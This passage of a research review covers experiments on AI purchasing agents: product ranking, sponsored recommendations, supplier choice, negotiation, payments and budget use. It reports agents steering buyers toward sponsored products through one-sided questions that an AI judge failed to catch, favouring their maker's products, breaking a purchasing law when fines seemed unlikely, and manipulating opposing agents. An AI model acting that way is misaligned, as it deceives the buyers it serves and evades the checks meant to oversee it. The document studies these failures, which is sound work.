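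The newest models in *Magentic Marketplace* are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its figures are also likely to be out of date. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* is more recent and tests seven models, including GPT-5.4, on comparison articles of the kind that agents find on the web. It rewords the articles using 19 techniques from advertising and communication research, without changing the product specifications. Every model's ranking changed with the wording, so better models still have the problem, at least when they rely on other people's reviews.

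### Agents that serve a seller's interest

In the mock shop, the agent worked for the buyer and the "Sponsored" label reduced sales. Results differ when the agent must also serve a platform that profits from the sale. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of research at Princeton and the University of Washington, reports a flight-booking test in which 15 of 23 models favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases.

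A sponsor can also influence a recommendation through the questions the agent asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones that have equal battery life. One pair is very comfortable, and the other is much better on a second quality. The agent asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A buyer who cares most about the second quality, then comfort, then battery life will truthfully answer "comfort", and so will a buyer who cares mainly about comfort. The agent can't tell them apart, so it recommends the same pair to both, which is the wrong pair for one of them.

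Li tested whether the question an AI model asks a buyer can steer the choice of product, using 40 cases involving chairs, vacuum cleaners, laptops and tents. One model questioned a simulated buyer, and a separate recommender, which didn't know who the sponsor was, chose a product based on the answer. When the question was neutral, the recommender picked the sponsored product in 40% of cases. It made no difference to tell the questioner that the platform would benefit from a certain sale but that it should stay helpful. Telling it to leave out the competitor's main strength raised the share to 70%, which made the outcome worse for the buyer in 12 cases and better in none.

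Comparing the recommendation with the buyer's answer would not have exposed the problem. An AI judge found the recommendation consistent with the answer in all 20 manipulated cases it reviewed, even though five of the recommendations were clearly poor choices for the buyer. The judge noticed the one-sided questions when Li asked it to check them separately. An approver in a firm would need to see the agent's questions to the requester as well as the chair it chose.

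Li represented each buyer as a set of numbers and decided how much each one valued comfort or battery life, so the measured loss isn't a loss of money or satisfaction. A real buyer might mention the missing quality unprompted, distrust the question, or not know what they want until they see the options. The test also can't show how often platforms ask harmful questions, because the ones in the test came from an explicit instruction.

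Li cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues on 2,012 people. A conversation with a persuasive AI led many more of them to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. But when participants could swap their book for a dollar, the researchers found no significant evidence that those who had talked to the AI valued their books less.

Agents can also favour a seller without any sponsorship. The newsletter Latent Space asked leading models to recommend products in 161 categories and found that they tended to prefer their own maker's coding assistant. Anthropic's models tended to recommend Claude Code and OpenAI's models tended to recommend Codex, although some GPT models recommended Claude. This creates a conflict of interest when a firm uses one of these models to help choose its software.

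National origin and reputation also affect models' preferences. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, put more than 2,000 questions to three model families and found that Gemini and GPT markedly favoured American entities. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found strong built-in preferences for some sources over others, including among product sellers, across 12 models, and warns that a fraudster could exploit them by impersonating a trusted brand. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), however, well-known brands dominated only when the products were otherwise identical. Once quality differed at all, the products' own properties explained 82% of the variation in the recommendations. Brand bias may therefore do little harm to a new supplier with a measurably better chair, but a supplier selling the same chair as a famous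 competitor could lose almost every order.

### Choosing suppliers for an organisation

Far fewer experiments cover organisational purchases. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose among five sellers of toner cartridges. A state rule required purchases over $1,000 to go to sellers certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The cheapest certified seller charged $5,200. An uncertified seller charged $2,800, delivered sooner and offered better quality.

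When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models always obeyed it. Mistral Small obeyed 96% of the time and GLM 4.7 Flash 83%. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. Some models seem to have treated the fine as a cost to weigh against the saving from breaking the rule, which was also $2,400. Unless an audit is certain, breaking the rule is cheaper on average.

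Average compliance across all combinations of wording and penalty ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model. These averages understate the agents' obedience, because a third of the combinations told them that the rule was not mandatory. More worryingly, no model complied more than 9% of the time on urgent orders, when the prompt stated the rule as a fact, described weak enforcement and included a pressing deadline. Adding an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked restored 100% compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash.

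The agent mentioned the rule in its explanation in 96% of violations, so an approver who reads explanations would usually notice. Because certification is a yes-or-no fact, a firm could also avoid the problem by using fixed-rule software to remove uncertified sellers before the agent sees the list.

In *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to compare six quotes for office chairs and place an order, a purchase very like the 40 chairs. Ten of 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) got it right. When a correction to the task's information arrived partway through, seven of those ten failed, and none of the other five succeeded. Each model had only one attempt at each version, so chance may explain some of the change. The test also included no leading proprietary models. Still, corrections are routine in purchasing, where delivery dates and quantities often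 change after the first quotes come in.

Like the delivery-limit test in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, these experiments use a handful of suppliers and a right answer that the researchers can check. None covers vendor security reviews, in which a buyer judges whether a supplier's systems would put the buyer's data at risk. These reviews depend heavily on documents that the supplier wrote about itself, so the false certificates in *Magentic Marketplace* are more relevant to them than any test of price comparison.

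### Why bids are harder to score than products

A mock shop gives the agent a complete list of products and their properties, but an organisation often starts without a complete specification. *Project management of the Canadian Hydrogen Observatory and Radio-transient Detector* (2026), an account of a telescope project, reports that defining requirements and then evaluating bids works reasonably well for common goods. For specialised equipment, one requirement can depend on another, and the team had to consult potential sellers before it could write the requirements. An agent that only scores finished bids would come in after much of the important work was done.

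The criteria also conflict. Suppose one seller offers chairs at $200 with a five-year warranty and another at $250 with an eight-year warranty. A common scoring method gives the best offer on each criterion full marks and the other a proportional share. If price counts for 70% and warranty for 30%, the first seller wins by 0.89 to 0.86. If price counts for 60% and warranty for 40%, the second wins by 0.88 to 0.85. Software can do either calculation perfectly, but the winner depends on the choice of weights, and the telescope team found it hard to set such weights in advance.

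Vendors already offer software for this step. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* lists an agent that automates more than 80% of bid analysis, but that figure comes from a catalogue's product description and doesn't measure whether the agent's rankings are right. The closest experiments are on research proposals, which, like bids, are long documents that evaluators have to judge on several criteria.

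*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) found weak agreement between models and experts. Averaging several models' scores worked best, but the correlation between these averages and the experts' scores was only 56% as high as the correlation between expert panels. The models did almost as well with only a title and abstract as with the full text, so the paper calls their scores "pattern-based guesses". A bid-scoring agent that worked this way would miss an unfavourable cancellation clause deep in the contract.

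Human reviewers are a weak standard too. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers of 4,000 social science proposals. A better test would use later outcomes. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) comes closer to this, using proposals for experiments at a US neutron research facility. The models were no worse than human reviewers at identifying proposals with high publication potential, and they cost less than a hundredth as much. They also compared proposals in pairs, which is too much work for people because 20 proposals make 190 pairs. An equivalent test for purchasing would check whether the agent's preferred suppliers later delivered on time and at the agreed price.

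The Spanish funder La Caixa already uses language models to identify proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and people quickly review those proposals before rejecting them. A purchasing department could do the same with many bids. Unlike a consumer, it would still have to justify its choice to managers, auditors and losing bidders, and public bodies may have a legal duty to give reasons. An agent's well-written paragraph about quality and value doesn't justify the award if moving a bid up the list changes the winner. The department would need to show that the same bid wins in any order.

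## Experiments on bargaining over price and terms

Once a firm has picked a seller, it still has to settle the price and terms. A quote of $250 a chair might come down to $230, or stay at $250 with free delivery. Researchers can judge bargaining more exactly than the ranking of bids, because they can design a deal with a known surplus (the total gain that the buyer and seller divide). They can then calculate how two rational negotiators would divide it and compare the agents' split with that result.

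### A contract over quantity and payment

Liang and Xu do this in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (80 units on average) or low (40 units), while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*, for at most ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. With demand *D*, their expected profits are

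buyer: 60 × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*

seller: *T* − 30*q*.

The term min(*D*, *q*) is the number of units the buyer sells, which is the smaller of the demand and the order. If demand is high and normally distributed, the best order is 80 units. These cost $2,400 to make, and the buyer can expect to sell about 76 of them for $4,560, so the surplus is about $2,160. With low demand, the best order is 40 units and the surplus is only about $960. A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend that demand is low, because the seller would then expect less money.

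Delay reduces both sides' profits, because each side's profit is multiplied by its own discount factor, between 0 and 1, for every round after the first. If both factors are 0.9, a surplus of $2,160 shrinks to $1,944 in the second round and $1,750 in the third, a loss of $410. The loss is larger when one side is impatient. If the buyer's factor is 0.4, the seller's is 0.9, and they split the $2,160 evenly in the third round, the buyer's $1,080 is worth $173 and the seller's is worth $875. Together, that is less than half of the original surplus.

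### How rational negotiators would bargain

Liang and Xu compare the agents' behavior with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best offer or reply given its beliefs about the other side, and updates those beliefs sensibly after every offer.

Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, in which neither side has private information, shows why rational negotiators agree quickly. Let *x* be the buyer's share of the surplus when the buyer proposes, and *y* the seller's share when the seller proposes. The buyer only has to offer the seller as much as the seller could get by waiting one round and proposing instead, and the same holds in reverse. With discount factors δ_B for the buyer and δ_S for the seller,

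*x* = 1 − δ_S × *y* and *y* = 1 − δ_B × *x*,

so *x* = (1 − δ_S) / (1 − δ_B × δ_S).

If the buyer and seller both have a discount factor of 0.9, a buyer who proposes first gets 53% of the surplus. If the seller's factor is 0.4 instead, the buyer gets 94%. Both sides can work this out before they start, so they gain nothing by haggling.

Private information delays agreement slightly. When the buyer makes the first offer, that offer reveals the demand, and the two sides agree in the first round. When the seller makes the first offer, a high-demand buyer accepts it immediately, while a low-demand buyer shows that demand is low by rejecting it and making a counter-offer, which leads to agreement in the second round. Rational negotiators would need 1.25 rounds on average.

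### Nearly every negotiation ends in a deal, but slowly

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (Qwen). In the 2,160 negotiations where each model bargained with a copy of itself, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before delay costs. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, and the delay destroyed 21–34% of the possible surplus, depending on the discount factors.

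Part of the delay came from the sellers' opening offers. Sellers proposed about 60 units on average, which is halfway between the two levels of demand and suits neither kind of buyer. Buyers who made the first offer did better, asking for about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low. High-demand buyers sometimes pretended to have low demand, but they did so least when they were impatient, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

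The measured loss from delay is a poor guide to what a firm would lose, because agents exchange offers in seconds and Liang and Xu describe the discounting as a stress test. In a company, the expensive delays would come from people. If a manager has to approve every counter-offer and takes a day each time, three rounds take three days, and the chairs may arrive after the new staff who need them. When the discount factors were removed from the prompt, the agents took even longer (4.02 rounds instead of 3.39 in comparable games), but the surplus they found didn't change significantly.

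More capable models captured more of the surplus but needed more rounds. The providers' strongest models captured 98.9% of the surplus in 3.25 rounds, compared with 91.0% in 2.75 rounds for the weakest tier. The order changes when delay is counted, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the weakest tier, keeping 79.3% of the surplus and Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, keeping only 50.8%.

### Contracts that lose money

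Both agents had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money. Agents in the weakest tier still agreed to contracts with an expected loss for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and 0.0% for the strongest.

Two older models that don't reason step by step before answering caused nearly all of these failures. GPT-4o-mini reached a loss-making contract 36.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 20.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model in the weakest tier that does reason, reached one 2.9% of the time. The problem is therefore probably rare in the models a firm would choose today, but it could return if a firm picks an old, cheap model to save on running costs across thousands of small orders.

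In 79% of the failures, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. For example, a low-demand buyer might pay $2,300 for 40 units because selling them all at $60 each would bring in $2,400, a $100 profit. But it can expect to sell only about 36 of them, for $2,160, so it loses $140 on average.

A few lines of code could do this calculation before the agent accepts. Liang and Xu's design leaves out the safeguards a firm would add, so the 19.2% measures the model on its own. An automatic check costs almost nothing per order, so by the break-even rule for reviews it is worth running even on purchases far too small to justify human review.

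### Which side gets the surplus

When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Liang and Xu also paired the three strongest models with one another. The table combines both sets of games and gives the buyer's share.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
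| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max was by far the weakest seller, whichever model was buying. It tended to add a margin to its costs and make passive counter-offers. A seller that adds 10% to a cost of $2,400 gets $240 of a $2,160 surplus and leaves the rest to the buyer. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus, and GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits.

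Liang and Xu call Gemini the strongest model in these mixed pairings, where it averaged 67% as a buyer. But that average includes games against the weak Qwen seller and none against a Gemini seller. Against any given seller, Qwen3-Max got the largest share as a buyer. A firm using this table would therefore choose Qwen3-Max as its purchasing agent, even though it was the weakest seller.

Capability alone did not predict how well the models bargained. Among models from the same provider, the stronger one got more. A GPT-5.2 buyer took 52% from a seller running the smaller GPT-5-mini, while a GPT-5-mini buyer took only 35% from a GPT-5.2 seller. Stronger agents also got better terms in Anthropic's Project Deal, where employees' agents traded real belongings. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) also reports wide differences in negotiating skill between AI agents and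 suggests that users may need to bring the best one. Across providers, however, Qwen3-Max sold badly to every buyer, even though it found nearly all the available surplus when it bargained with itself.

This is why Liang and Xu treat the provider as the more reliable predictor of who gains. The evidence for that is thin, though, because it covers only three providers, and the buyer's share varied more among Qwen models, from 53% to 91%, than between the providers' averages. Liang and Xu also warn that the shares apply only to particular versions and need measuring again after updates. A firm would learn more by testing the exact model it plans to use against several likely opponents.

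### Patience as an instruction

The discount factors in the prompt affected the split more than the choice of model did. In games between the three strongest models, the buyer got 81% when it was the more patient side and 46% when the seller was, a gap of about 35 points. Swapping which provider's model bought and which sold changed the split by 7–18 points. Patience raised a side's share, as theory predicts, but by less than in the equilibrium. When models bargained with themselves, an impatient buyer got 40%, compared with about 13% in equilibrium, and a patient buyer got 71%, compared with about 91%.

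Liang and Xu also report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. But the four factors in that calculation (patience, demand, who opens the bargaining and the model's tier) explain only about 15% of the total variation, and the provider isn't one of them.

A human negotiator's patience depends on the actual cost of waiting, but a firm can set an agent's patience in the prompt, so a firm in a hurry can tell its agent to bargain as if it were not. Liang and Xu tested whether this helps the firm by varying one side's prompted patience while keeping the other side's patience factor at 0.9. When waiting cost the firm little, all nine models did best on average as sellers when the prompt gave the firm's true patience. As buyers, five of the nine did better when the prompt understated it, perhaps because they closed sooner. When waiting cost more, seven of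 the nine did better as sellers when the prompt overstated the firm's patience.

These gains are probably overstated, because they come from the best of three settings, picked after seeing the results. The experiment also told each agent the other side's discount factor, whereas a real chair seller would not know how soon the buyer's new staff start. It did not test what happens when both firms prompt their agents to be patient, which is how Hadfield and Koh expect bargaining between agents to break down. Commercial systems such as Pactum's give the agent permitted ranges and fallback rules instead of a discount factor.

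### A competition between prompts

Liang and Xu varied the model and kept the instructions largely fixed. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) instead ran every agent on GPT-4o-mini and let 278 people write the instructions.

Entrants first practised with agents that haggled over a used lamp. Their agents then bargained over a used table in a preliminary round, and the entrants revised their prompts after seeing the results. The 197 agents in the final round negotiated the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, so the same prompt had to work for both a landlord and a tenant. The organisers told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, to give the prompts as much influence as possible. They scored agents on the value they claimed, the total value they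 created with the other side, the impression they left and the number of messages they needed.

Between 63% and 75% of negotiations ended in a deal, depending on the scenario, far below the 98.9% in Liang and Xu's experiment. The rules probably explain much of the gap. Liang and Xu's agents got nothing without a deal, so any profitable contract was better than none. Agents in the competition had an alternative, such as buying the chair from a used-furniture store, and were reminded that they could walk away.

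That penalized agents for annoying the other side. Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). Agents with warmer prompts closed more deals, and they earned more points in the two contracts with several issues. Among completed deals, however, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents claimed more value.

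A dominant agent can get more from each deal it closes than a warm agent and still average fewer points, because it closes fewer deals. In the contracts with several issues, an agent that failed to agree got 500 points. In a hypothetical case, a warm agent reaches agreement in 80% of its negotiations at 1,600 points each, and a dominant one in 60% at 1,800. Including the failed negotiations, the warm agent averages 1,380 points and the dominant one 1,280.

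MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, but it struggled to claim value because other agents walked away so often. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as it could from the deal, and it did well at both. On average, entrants made their agents colder and more dominant between the two rounds, so many had apparently expected toughness to work.

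The overall winner, NegoMate, relied on preparation. Before every negotiation, its prompt made the model work through its role, how much each issue mattered and when it should walk away. A person could prepare this way for one important meeting but hardly for nearly 400. Some other entrants claimed a lot of value by manipulating opposing agents, so a firm's agent has to be able to resist such attempts.

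The link between warmth and success is a correlation, since nobody assigned warmth at random, and people who write warm prompts may also write clearer ones. All the agents ran on the model with the most loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's tests. A stronger model might prepare without a prompt telling it to, which would shrink NegoMate's advantage.

The final version, published in *PNAS* in 2026, covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers, according to Liang and Xu, up from 180,098 and 278 in the preprint. MIT Sloan reports the same findings on warmth and preparation, and says that warm agents "consistently outperformed" ruthless ones. The preprint's result for completed deals corrects that claim, which matters especially for a buyer whose supplier is unlikely to walk away.

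### Who writes the instructions

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra tested whether the outcome of a negotiation depends on who writes the agents' prompts. The agents negotiated over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal between them created a surplus of $4,000. At a price of $19,000, for example, the buyer gains $3,000 and the seller $1,000. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buying agent and one for a selling agent, and could simulate as many negotiations as they liked before submitting the instructions. Their bonus rose with the surplus their agents won, so everyone had the same goal.

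When AI agents bargained on people's behalf, the outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. The text of the prompts explained about 63% of the variation. Personal characteristics of the people who wrote the prompts, such as gender and personality, explained about 17%, although the agents had no information about them. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those in bargaining between people, so a good haggler isn't necessarily good at instructing an agent. Imas and colleagues call skill at instructing an agent "machine fluency". They also found that better models made little difference.

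That last finding seems to conflict with the large gaps between models in Liang and Xu's experiment, but the two designs vary different things. Liang and Xu gave all models similar instructions, so the outcome depended on each model's own habits. A participant's detailed instructions may override many of those habits. Neither design shows whether a firm would gain more from a better model or from a better prompt writer.

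When AI agents bargain for a purchasing department, negotiating skill matters in writing the prompt. If one employee writes the prompt for all the small orders, a habit such as conceding too early affects the negotiations with every supplier. But the firm can find the habit by simulating negotiations and correct it once, which is much easier than retraining ten buyers.

### Bargaining with people

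Most of these experiments put AI agents on both sides, whereas Walmart's supplier chatbot bargains with people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people with language models and with purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. Groups of people and groups of language models achieved similar total surplus, though the models made more conservative offers. The statistical agents did best, making aggressive proposals that others often rejected. A firm may therefore not need a language model for a narrow, well-defined bargaining problem, except to handle the conversation.

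*PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* reports a more favourable result for language models, with its agents outperforming trained business students. Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people complete 1,550 negotiations against the competition's agents. People's ratings of an agent correlated moderately (0.54) with other agents' ratings, so an agent that other agents rate highly will often get a high rating from a supplier's sales manager too.

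### Threats, relationships and long contracts

A buyer's best argument is often a quote from a rival seller. If a second seller offers the chairs at $235, the buyer can credibly threaten to leave the first, so collecting quotes is part of the negotiation. Liang and Xu's agents had no alternative to a deal. The agents in the competition and the car experiment had one, but its value was fixed in advance, so both tested whether an agent uses an alternative well, not whether it can find a better one.

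Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. A small supplier that gets half its income from one large customer is in that position, so the customer's agent could be rude and still get the price it wants.

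A supplier who feels cheated might later deliver late, put the customer's urgent orders last or raise the price at renewal. The competition scored agents on the impression they left, but each negotiation was a single encounter, so a bad impression never hurt an agent in a later deal. Vaccaro and colleagues list repeated negotiations as a subject for future research and suggest that warmth could matter more in them.

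Longer contracts also need terms that these experiments barely cover. A three-year cleaning contract has to settle who pays if wages rise in the second year, what happens if the firm moves to a smaller office, and how either side can end the agreement. The rental and employment scenarios come closest, because agents could trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. But the organisers set the points for each outcome in advance, and the scenarios did not simulate the years after signing.

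In a company, someone has to supply those values. Suppose the chair seller offers 2% off the $10,000 order for payment now instead of in 60 days. If borrowing costs the firm 6% a year, waiting 60 days saves it about $99, so the $200 discount is the better deal. An agent can easily calculate this once it has the interest rate, but it also needs to find out from the budget holder whether the firm has the cash this month.

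## Experiments on paying sellers and managing a budget

Once a firm has agreed on a price, it has to pay the right seller the right amount once and keep its total spending within the budget. An agent that bargains 40 chairs down from $250 to $230 each saves $800, but loses $9,200 if it pays the invoice twice. Payments are easier to grade than bargains because each one either matches the order or doesn't. Budget decisions are harder to grade, since whether to keep spending depends on what the next dollar is likely to achieve.

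### Duplicate payments and overcharging

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 AI models buy financial data for a client with small amounts of real digital currency, using x402, a protocol for paying per web request. The sellers in the 80 payment tasks were simulated. The agent had a budget (2.4 cents in one task), chose what to buy and from whom, and submitted an answer and an expense report. Software then compared every charge with the seller's quote, the delivery and the report. Twenty-six tasks centred on dishonest sellers, who might ask for a second payment or quote more than the listed price.

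GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon made no payment or budget errors and passed all but one of the 80 tasks. Across all 12 models, 175 of 960 runs failed, and 119 of those failures involved a money error. The table shows seven of the models, and its last column includes the cost of running the model.

| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a money error | Dishonest-seller tasks passed | Average cost per task |
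|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 0% | 100% | $1.15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.8% | 0% | 96.2% | $1.43 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.5% | 0% | 100% | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.5% | 0% | 96.2% | $0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.5% | 15.0% | 26.9% | $0.44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 35.0% | 34.6% | $0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45.0% | 32.5% | 7.7% | $0.07 |

The more expensive models were mostly more careful, but GPT-6.1 Sol made no money errors and cost less than a fifth as much as Claude Fable 5.2.

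Two tricks accounted for 112 of the 141 times a seller cheated an agent. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. When a seller quoted more than the listed price, agents paid in 60 of 343 cases. Agents could have caught both tricks by checking their own purchase history or the price list.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. This looks more like a fixed habit than a series of slips. A firm could detect such a habit by sending the agent a few false invoices before giving it a real account. Testing whether the agent stays within budget would not have revealed the problem, since Sonnet passed all 27 budgeting tasks.

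Failing a task didn't always cost the client more than passing it. In one task, a seller asked both Claude models to pay another $0.001 for a company filing. Opus refused and bought the filing from a different seller, spending $0.022 in total, including $0.010 for that purchase. Sonnet paid again and failed the task, but spent only $0.013 in total. This grading is arguably reasonable, because a buyer who pays such requests will probably get more of them. But the failure rate therefore measures how often agents accept a bad charge, not how much money they lose.

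Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway all 12 models ran through and presumably gains when firms let agents pay for things.

### An agent's own running costs

A purchasing agent spends its principal's money on sellers and on inference, the cost of running the AI model. The other half of *Agent Money Benchmark* shows how different the two amounts can be. In it, agents bought live data to answer 76 research questions, such as why the odds of an interest-rate cut had moved. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models tested, scored the answers out of 100, and the researchers then reviewed every score.

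Chen and colleagues combine both halves into an estimate of waste. The cost of a task, *C*, is what the agent paid for data plus the inference cost. The wasted fraction, *u*, is 0 for a payment task that the agent passed and 1 for one that it failed. For a research answer, *u* is the share of points it missed, so an answer that scores 80 wastes 20% of its cost. In each half, the wasted share of spending is

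*r* = Σ(*C* × *u*) / Σ*C*,

and the waste per $100, if $50 goes to payment tasks and $50 to research, is

*W* = 50 × *r*(payments) + 50 × *r*(research).

Claude Fable 5.2 wasted the least, $21 of $100 (50 × 0.027 + 50 × 0.392), and GPT-6 Luna wasted the most, $70.80. Hardly any of Fable's $21 went to sellers. On an average research question, Fable spent $0.0068 on data and $2.20 on inference, so only about 15 cents of the $50 for research paid for data. More than $19 of the $21 was the cost of running the model on answers that turned out incomplete. The client's budget capped only the data purchases, so an agent could stay within a limit of a few cents while running up a bill of over $2.

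Waste per $100 also doesn't show how much each model spent. Based on the average costs in the paper, the full set of tasks cost about $283 with Fable and $7.50 with Luna. Fable wasted 24.4% of its total, or about $69, and Luna wasted 73.9%, or about $5.50. Fable had the best score but wasted about twelve times as much money as Luna, which had the worst. Luna still isn't a good purchasing agent, because it failed more than half of the payment tasks, and paying a $9,200 invoice twice would cost as much as running Fable on more than 6,000 of them.

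The size of the order determines which of the two costs matters more. Suppose an agent saves 5% on an order and the purchase takes about as much work as one of these payment tasks. The saving covers the inference cost if the order is worth at least about $29 with Fable, which costs $1.43 per task, or about $5 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs 26 cents. The chairs are far above both figures, but a box of pens may not be.

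The models also tended to spend more on the questions they answered worse. GPT-6 Astra missed 31% of the points on average, but 65.5% when questions are weighted by cost, and the weighted figure was higher for all 12 models. Hard questions take more work, so this doesn't prove that the agents should have given up sooner. That depends on whether they could have known they would fail.

### Spending on after failure is likely

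*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can estimate how much more budget they need to finish a task. It separates an internal budget, the computing that an agent's reasoning uses, from an external budget, the money, time and storage space that its actions commit. Five models, including GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.7, first worked through tasks without a budget constraint. The researchers then replayed each run and asked the same model at every step how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

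The test covered four settings: box-pushing puzzles, research questions, software repair and a simulated warehouse. In all 20 pairings of model and setting, the model underestimated what it still needed more often than it overestimated it. On runs that ended in failure, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their predictions became pessimistic only in the last fifth. A manager who relied on the agent for a warning would get it when little of the budget was left to save.

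Even so, Lin and colleagues calculated that if software ended a run the first time the model declared it impossible, this would save 28–64% of the tokens used on failed runs. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and that providers charge for. The overall success rate would fall by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would save the most tokens but also wrongly give up most often. The models' predictions of failure are therefore somewhat useful, but something outside the model has to request them and stop the run.

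The warehouse is the setting closest to purchasing. The agent buys and distributes stock over 24 simulated weeks, with limits on total cost, time and storage space, and the data come from real businesses. The models' ranges contained the true remaining amount only 17–50% of the time, depending on the model. For total cost, a straight-line projection was often just as accurate. If an agent has spent *C* after *k* of *T* rounds, the projection is that it will need another

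(*C* / *k*) × *T* − *C*.

An agent that has spent $3,000 after four of 12 rounds would need $6,000 more at the same rate, so a spreadsheet could raise an alarm if only $5,000 were left. The models did beat the projection on storage space, especially early in a run, perhaps because a warehouse doesn't fill at a steady rate. Training on this setting also helped, and a small open model's ranges for cost then contained the true figure 78.5% of the time, though training on one task carried over poorly to others.

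Lin and colleagues asked for these estimates separately from the work itself, so their results can't show whether an agent that expects to run out of money would start buying less.

### Whether the budget changes what an agent buys

To test that, researchers have to change the budget and see whether the agent acts differently. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) contains 304 tasks in which every action has a price: 18 units for a keyword search, 70 for a web search, 260 for in-depth research and 520 for calling a human. The agent has to decide whether the cheap evidence is good enough or it should pay for more.

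On 115 of the tasks, the cheap sources don't contain the answer, and finding it costs about 322 units. With a budget of 202, GPT-5.4 sensibly never bought the in-depth research, which it couldn't afford. With a budget of 370 it bought the research once, and with 644 three times. It spent little mainly because it usually didn't look for the answer, using no tools at all in 64–79% of these runs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. On 72 tasks where a cheap search was enough, it bought in-depth research 1.4% of the time with a budget of 90 or 240 units, but 19.4% of the time with 480. All three models in this part of the test spent more on average as the budget grew, although the tasks stayed the same. Human departments sometimes do the same near the end of the financial year. Wu and colleagues write that "Budget compliance is not budget conditioning", meaning that an agent can stay within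 a limit without using it to decide what is worth buying.

These three models are no longer the leading ones, and each had a single attempt per task and budget. Claude Opus 4.8, working through Anthropic's coding tool, solved 65% of the tasks, compared with 24% for the best of the three. This is evidence that newer agents find more answers, but it doesn't show whether they spend more wisely, because that version of the test didn't record which priced actions the agent took.

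An agent can also spend the right amount too early. Suppose a firm can afford annual contracts with three repair services and doesn't yet know which machines break down most. It should wait for a machine to fail twice before signing, because a contract for a rare fault would use up a third of the budget. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave models a problem with the same structure. The agent faced a stream of 60 tasks of eight types, three common and five rare, and could acquire three reusable tools, each of which handled every later task of its type.

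In an abstract version, the tasks were coloured balls and the agent chose which colours to keep. Four leading models mostly waited for a colour to come up again, making only 4–28% of their choices when a colour first appeared. In another version, the agent had to write a working script for each type of task. The order of the types and the budget were the same, but the models made 88–100% of their choices when a type first appeared. The share rose from 24% to 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 4% to 99% for Claude Opus 4.8.

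The models could evidently follow a sensible spending rule, but they stopped following it when they also had a task to do. That task was writing scripts, so the size of the effect may be different in purchasing. But even if an agent describes a good way to divide a budget, its manager still knows little about what it will do in practice.

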